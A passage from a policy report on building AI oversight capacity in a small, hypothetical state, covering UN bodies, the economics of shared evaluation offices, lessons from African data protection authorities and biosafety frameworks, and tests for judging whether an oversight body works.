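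Some of the language work has also been done already. AfroBench, a test set from the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages. It measures how well models perform tasks, not how safe they are, and many of its tasks come from English originals. It also relied on temporary computing credits from Google and OpenAI.

Some good evaluation needs little computing power. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation, to study speech recognition in two African languages. Several governments could share a computing budget for projects like this long before they agree on a joint institute.

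### The United Nations

A government with no scientists of its own can use the preliminary report of the UN's Scientific Panel to brief ministers and update its risk register. The panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve independently of their governments and employers. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines chair the panel, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members wrote the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

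The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). A small state that asks for training or computing power will therefore find allies there, but the Dialogue gives it no right to receive either.

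The next session is planned for New York in May 2027. Before then, Torvia's diplomats could agree with other small states on one specific request, such as a shared list of officials to call after an AI incident, and ask a larger country to sponsor it.

The proposed capacity fund could eventually be more useful to Torvia than a seat at the Dialogue. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund. But in July Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said it was too early to discuss figures and that the fund would not exist before September. It is unclear whether the fund has received any money since. Torvia can prepare an application, but it should not count on the fund in its 2027 budget.

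### Whether sharing is worth the cost

Suppose ten countries each have $300,000 a year for AI oversight. Separately, each can hire three people at $100,000, which makes 30 in total. Together they have $3 million, and if coordination takes 20 percent, the remaining $2.4 million pays for 24 people. That is six fewer people, so sharing makes sense only if it avoids enough duplicated work to make up for them.

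Let *s* be the share of each country's work that is the same everywhere. One team can do this common work with 3*s* posts, leaving 24 − 3*s* for local work. Ten separate offices repeat the common work and have 30 − 30*s* posts left for local work. The shared team has more time for local work when

24 − 3*s* > 30 − 30*s*, or *s* > 6/27 ≈ 0.22.

If one post in three does work common to all the countries, separate offices have 20 posts left for local work and the shared team has 23. If only one post in ten does common work, the separate offices have 27 left and the shared team has fewer than 24.

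This calculation assumes that someone in a shared office can review a Torvian hospital's software as well as a Torvian official can. They usually can't, because they may not know the language and have no legal right to inspect the hospital. A better plan is for each country to keep two people at home and contribute $100,000 towards shared specialists. After coordination costs, the ten contributions pay for eight specialists. The countries still have 20 people for local work, and the eight can specialise in subjects such as cybersecurity or testing in several languages. This makes 28 posts in total, two fewer than ten separate offices would have.

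The number of specialists could change with pay and membership. If the host city is expensive and each specialist costs $160,000, the same money pays for five. If two countries leave and coordination still costs $200,000, the remaining money pays for six at the original salary. Even eight specialists could not replace Britain's institute, so they should concentrate on public models and languages that larger institutes neglect.

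Countries are slow to make decisions together. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Baerbock called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". Ten countries should agree more easily, but a new model may come out before their next meeting. They can approve a yearly plan by majority vote and let the director spend a fixed part of the budget on urgent tests.

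The host country may also come to dominate. In the Network's exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the main tests and built the analysis tools. Members can reduce this risk by choosing a director from outside the host country and requiring the office to give every member copies of its data and code. With those copies, the other members can continue the work if the host withdraws.

Secrecy limits what a shared office can tell its members. A developer may trust one government with a restricted model but not ten, and intelligence services usually require recipients to ask before passing secrets on. The office could therefore learn of a weakness in Torvia's hospital software and be unable to warn Torvia. It should mainly handle information that it can send to every member, such as the internet addresses an AI agent used, and leave classified warnings to direct contacts between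 governments.

A finance minister might also see the $100,000 contribution as a reason to cut the two posts at home. Torvia would then receive test results that nobody had the time to read or the authority to act on. There is little evidence on how often this would happen, but the agreement can guard against it. Each member should name the officials who receive the results and report each year on what they did with them. A member that leaves those posts empty should lose its vote.

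## Judging whether an oversight role works

An AI oversight body can be fully staffed and still achieve little. A *nominal institution* has the expected form but does not perform its function. It is hard to recognise because the features an outsider sees first, such as a director and a published strategy, are also the easiest to copy.

### How a body can look right and do little

The best-known explanation comes from research on development aid. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes governments that copy the outward form of successful foreign institutions, which hides how little has changed. The paper calls this *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from biology for species that evolve to look like unrelated ones, such as an edible butterfly that resembles an inedible one.

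An organisation has to convince others that it deserves its budget, either by getting results or by resembling organisations that people already respect. If ministers and donors cannot recognise results or do not reward them, resemblance is safer, and staff learn to follow procedure instead of solving problems. Donors encourage this when they pay for a new law or a training course, because a government can deliver either without improving any service.

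The new organisation then often gets tasks far beyond its ability, which Pritchett and colleagues call *premature load bearing*. It fails and loses the supporters who might have let it learn on smaller tasks. Kenya's AI bill carried this risk because it gave a new commissioner 16 functions at once. Pritchett and colleagues say a country is in a *capability trap* when the state's ability hardly grows through repeated reforms.

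Researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent in rural parts of several Indian states in 1996. The government then expanded budgets, buildings and training, but a preliminary figure from 2008 was again 48 percent. Mozambique adopted modern budget laws and software, and averaged a B for changes on paper but a C for putting them into practice. In the Solomon Islands, a new courthouse that cost millions of dollars was used twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited.

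Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to catch up with Singapore. Sixty years after independence, Myanmar scored 2.5 on a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10. It had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. The 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average.

These figures show stagnation, but not that copying caused it. The scores are subjective, and a straight line drawn over centuries should not be read as a forecast. The three examples do show form without function, but the authors chose them from cases they knew well. A proper test would also count the countries that copied and succeeded.

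In 2013, Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, gave several examples of countries borrowing from abroad. Japan in the late nineteenth century copied Britain's postal system, France's police and Prussia's army, then adapted them. Chile and Sweden used foreign ideas in successful budget reforms. Krause also thinks a government may be sensible to adopt a form it does not believe in if doing so brings cheaper loans. He considers copying harmful when the government is too fragmented to act for itself and foreign-funded advisers plan and carry out the reform, which he calls "institutional ventriloquism". In a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, seven tried to introduce budgets covering several years, and only one succeeded.

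Krause is right that copying an institution is not wrong in itself. But insincere copying does more damage in oversight than in budgeting, because a parliament that thinks an AI office is checking hospital software may stop asking about the software.

Copying also seems to work mainly on the parts of an organisation that are visible, peripheral and controlled by a few professionals. Andrews (2009) argued this in *Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform*, a study of 31 African countries. If the same holds for AI, a small team can write a good strategy long before hundreds of hospitals change how they use software.

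### What happened to data protection authorities

The oldest AI institutes are about three years old, so older regulators are a better guide to what happens after an oversight body launches. Data protection authorities are among the closest comparisons because they oversee how organisations use software. The dates below come from *Data Protection Authorities in Africa* (Babalola and Sesan, 2021).

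| Country | Law passed | Authority set up or members in office | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | 2001 | 2015 | 14 years |
| Burkina Faso | 2004 | 2007 | 3 years |
| Tunisia | 2004 | 2008 | 4 years |
| Senegal | 2008 | 2008 | Under a year |
| Angola | 2011 | 2019 | 8 years |
| Algeria | 2018 | None by mid-2021 | At least 3 years |

In Algeria, the delay held up the whole law, because it could not take effect until the authority existed. EU governments were also late to designate their AI authorities, so the problem is not confined to poor countries.

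Babalola and Sesan covered 30 countries and recorded only investigations and penalties that they could verify. They found that the authorities had published little or nothing about either. Some authorities may have done more than they disclosed, but a person whose data a company has misused cannot tell whether they did.

More African countries now have data protection authorities. *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* cites a count in which 15 of 32 countries with data protection rules had not yet set up an authority. By 2025, 39 countries had laws and 34 had authorities, according to a company report in Business Today Kenya's *African Countries Playing Catch-Up in Data Privacy Protection*. The two counts may use different definitions, but the increase is believable.

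Independence, money and staff are harder to secure. In June 2023, Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* judged only 16 authorities, fewer than half of those it examined, to be meaningfully independent in structure. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022) describe new authorities around the world with small budgets and very few staff, and say many of these authorities are tied to the ministries they should check. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) also lists funding as a significant barrier for new African authorities. IAPP reports that someone in Nigeria sued the government for not funding the authority, and that the authority in Mauritius complained that a budget cut had stopped it from hiring competent staff. These accounts establish a shortage, but they give too few figures to work out how much money or how many people an authority needs.

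Kenya's authority has acted despite being short of money, but it took a court to deal with a foreign company. The commissioner took office in November 2020, a year after the law passed, and in September 2023 fined a local lender, nightspot and school. The authority also ordered the foreign company behind Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data. The company "flagrantly ignored the order", according to a report by the campaign group Access Now, as described by IAPP. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of the data.

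### What 123 biosafety frameworks produced

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) led a much larger effort to build regulators. In 2000, countries adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and UNEP then helped governments write national biosafety frameworks. Each framework was supposed to contain a policy, legal rules, a way to handle applications, monitoring, and public participation. Most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund.

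UNEP planned to help 100 countries develop national biosafety frameworks in three and a half years. It reached 123, but the last national project ended in November 2011, more than ten years after the start. The programme cost about $47 million, including regional workshops, or roughly $380,000 per framework. *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) examined what followed.

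| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Countries funded | 123 |
| Frameworks written | 123 |
| Frameworks rated at least moderately satisfactory | 23 of a sample of 37 |
| Countries reporting that their legal rules were fully in place | 11 of 37 |
| Countries reporting adequate capacity to handle applications | 6 of 37 |
| Countries moving steadily towards a working system | 25–30 percent |

Another 25 to 30 percent had taken no significant steps, and the rest had parts of a system, such as a law without regulations. UNEP's *National Biosafety Frameworks* presents a slightly different total, 121 countries that had mostly finished by May 2012, as an achievement, but does not report how many of the systems worked.

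UNEP's own evaluation office engaged the two evaluators, who scored the 37 frameworks and visited several countries. To judge what happened next, they used the final evaluations of 19 follow-up projects and the reports governments file under the treaty. Governments tend to describe themselves favourably, so the true number of working systems may be lower. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and some of these countries might have built a system without UNEP.

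The fund's evaluation office, GEF IEO, had already identified the main weakness in 2005. After visiting 11 countries and reviewing 38 frameworks, it concluded that the projects had too little money and underestimated conditions in each country.

Delays also undid some of the programme's work. While officials in Mauritius waited for the government to approve the regulations, they lost the skills they had acquired. Laos, Egypt and Kenya each took almost ten years to adopt a law. For Torvia, this is a reason to train its evaluator on a real system as soon as the amendment passes rather than two years earlier.

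Officials in Honduras and Kenya told the evaluators that they could not produce a better risk assessment than the company applying for approval. They could still check the company's assessment for gaps. An AI body that cannot repeat a developer's tests can likewise check the developer's system card for gaps.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Only 13 of the 37 countries had ever received an application to release a GMO, so an idle biosafety office may have had nothing to decide. AI systems are already in use almost everywhere, and no one has to apply for approval before people can use a chatbot, so an AI office with no cases after two years has a weaker excuse. On the other hand, a government can stop seed at the border, and one country's assessment of a crop can help another for years, while a test of an AI model may be out of date within months. Data protection authorities also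 usually have legal powers that most AI institutes lack, so they should be better at enforcement.

### Six tests and how to game them

A performance target can encourage an oversight body to imitate a working institution without doing its work, which is the problem the target should prevent. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buntaine, Parks and Buch, 2017) links the poor record of international efforts to build institutions to the targets those efforts pursue. Counting strategies or workshops rewards a body for looking busy. The following tests are closer to measuring whether the body does its job, but a director under pressure can game any of them, so each needs a second measure.

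| Test | How to game it | What to measure beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by the role's advice | Recommend what the ministry already planned | The ministry's written plan before the advice, and error rates a year later |
| Information requests answered | Ask only easy questions | The share answered in full, and what the body did about refusals |
| Days from incident to notice | Leave out incidents with an uncertain start date | Incidents that the body first learned of from the press |
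| Findings published against the government's wishes | Pick a fight over something trivial | The share of all finished reviews that the body published, and how long each took |
| Key posts filled | Appoint someone unqualified, or an acting head for years | Days each post was vacant, and reviews the holder completed |
| Budget spent | Buy equipment in the last month of the year | The share spent on reviews and incidents |

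A changed decision is the most important result and the hardest to establish. Before giving advice, the oversight body should write down what the ministry intends to do. It should then record what the ministry did, because a minister may thank the body and still sign the original contract. If a welfare office planned to buy a scoring system but required a trial first after receiving advice, the advice probably mattered.

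The incident test should measure both the time from an event to its discovery and the time from discovery to notification, because the first can be longer, as it was in Australia's Medicare breach. A sudden rise in reported incidents may be a good sign if organisations have started to trust the oversight body.

Even in a healthy system, an oversight body will rarely publish against the government's wishes. If it never does, it may be timid, it may have found nothing embarrassing, or the minister may accept criticism. The head of the body can make this a more useful test by logging every request to delay or soften a finding, and who made it, and giving the log to the audit office.

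Small bodies should not turn these results into percentages. If Torvia's authority completes four reviews in a year, a single decision moves its success rate by 25 percentage points. A parliamentary committee would learn more by reading all four reviews. It should also agree on the tests before the work starts and have the audit office do the scoring, because a body that scores itself tends to be generous.

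### Three AI bodies from the outside

The table applies the tests to bodies in Britain, the EU and Kenya, a lower-middle-income country. *Unknown* marks points the public record does not appear to settle.

| Test | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Kenya's AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Ministers used its Mythos results to warn companies; *unknown* whether they would have done so anyway | *Unknown*; its first formal requests went out in August 2026 | *Unknown* |
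| Requests answered | Cannot compel answers; tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1 | Can compel answers; *unknown* how many companies replied in full | No known power to compel answers |
| Days to notice | *Unknown*; developers have no duty to report | *Unknown*; developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | *Unknown*; no known duty to report |
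| Findings against the government's wishes | None known | None known against the Commission's wishes | None known |
| Posts filled | A director and more than 100 technical staff; vacancies *unknown* | More than 125 staff in 2025, after delays in filling senior posts | A permanent team of *unknown* size |
| Budget spent | About £66 million a year available; spending *unknown* | *Unknown* | *Unknown* |

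On this record, Britain's institute is clearly more than nominal. There is less evidence that it is independent, because its best-known findings are about foreign developers rather than its own government.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, but had barely begun to use them by late 2026. How companies answer its August requests will help show whether those powers work. If companies can reply late or incompletely without consequence, the powers will start to look like Kenya's order to Worldcoin.

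Kenya's institute is the hardest to judge. It did substantive work for the International Network's joint tests, but there is no public sign that it has changed how a Kenyan ministry or company uses AI. It may have had little influence, or its influence may not have been publicized. The Kenyan government could resolve this by publishing a single page that lists the institute's staff, its spending, and each piece of advice it gave and what happened as a result. If the institute could not fill that page after another year, it would be fair to call it nominal.

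No outsider can see a report that a government suppressed, so "none known" in the fourth row is weak evidence for all three.

### When to repair, merge or close a role

Governments tend to respond to failure with a new policy, more training or more money. Pritchett and colleagues warn that these can all leave the cause unaddressed. They also warn against building a separate, well-funded project around the failing body. Such a project may succeed while its grant lasts but leave the body it was meant to help as weak as before.

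*Repair* makes sense when the body does useful work and one identifiable obstacle stops that work from having an effect. In *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) recommend starting from a specific local problem, trying possible solutions, learning quickly from the results, and involving the many people who must make a change work, not just a few outside experts. For an AI body, that could mean spending six months on the error rate of one hospital system, with the nurses who use it, before writing any national standard. The approach is sensible but needs a minister who will tolerate small failures.

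*Merging* is better when the task still matters but the body is too small to do it, or when another body has the powers it lacks. Albania and Tanzania abandoned separate biosafety laws and put the rules into environmental law and a government decree, which Risoli and Niggebrügge call practical and wise. The larger body may absorb the money and drop the work, so the merger terms should specify which official takes over and how many reviews are due each year.

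*Closing* an oversight body is right when the risk has gone, when another body already does the work better, or when attempts to repair it have failed and no suitable organisation can host it. An ineffective body is worse than none if it lets ministers claim that someone is watching the risk. But a minister may also call a body useless because it was right about something embarrassing, so the recommendation to close it should come from the audit office or parliament.

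Torvia's audit office will face this choice when it reviews the data protection authority's new powers after three years. Suppose the authority planned 12 reviews and finished 10. Ministries answered nine of them on time but corrected only two systems. The audit office reads the other eight reviews and finds that in six, the ministry accepted the fault but its supplier charged too much to fix it. The authority is doing its job, and the remedy is a contract clause that makes suppliers correct serious errors at their own cost.

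If the authority had instead finished only three reviews because its evaluator's post was vacant for 20 of the 36 months, a contract clause would not help. Torvia could move the reviews to the audit office, or buy an evaluator's time from a shared regional team while the authority kept its power to suspend systems. If ministries had ignored every finding and the authority had never used that power, the audit office should ask why before recommending anything, because a head who was afraid to act would need better protection from dismissal, while one who was uninterested would need to be replaced.

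Whichever option Torvia chooses, someone must take over the open cases, the test data and the list of developers' emergency contacts before the old office shuts. The duty officer's number should keep working during the handover, because a developer reporting a breach may not know that the government has reorganised.
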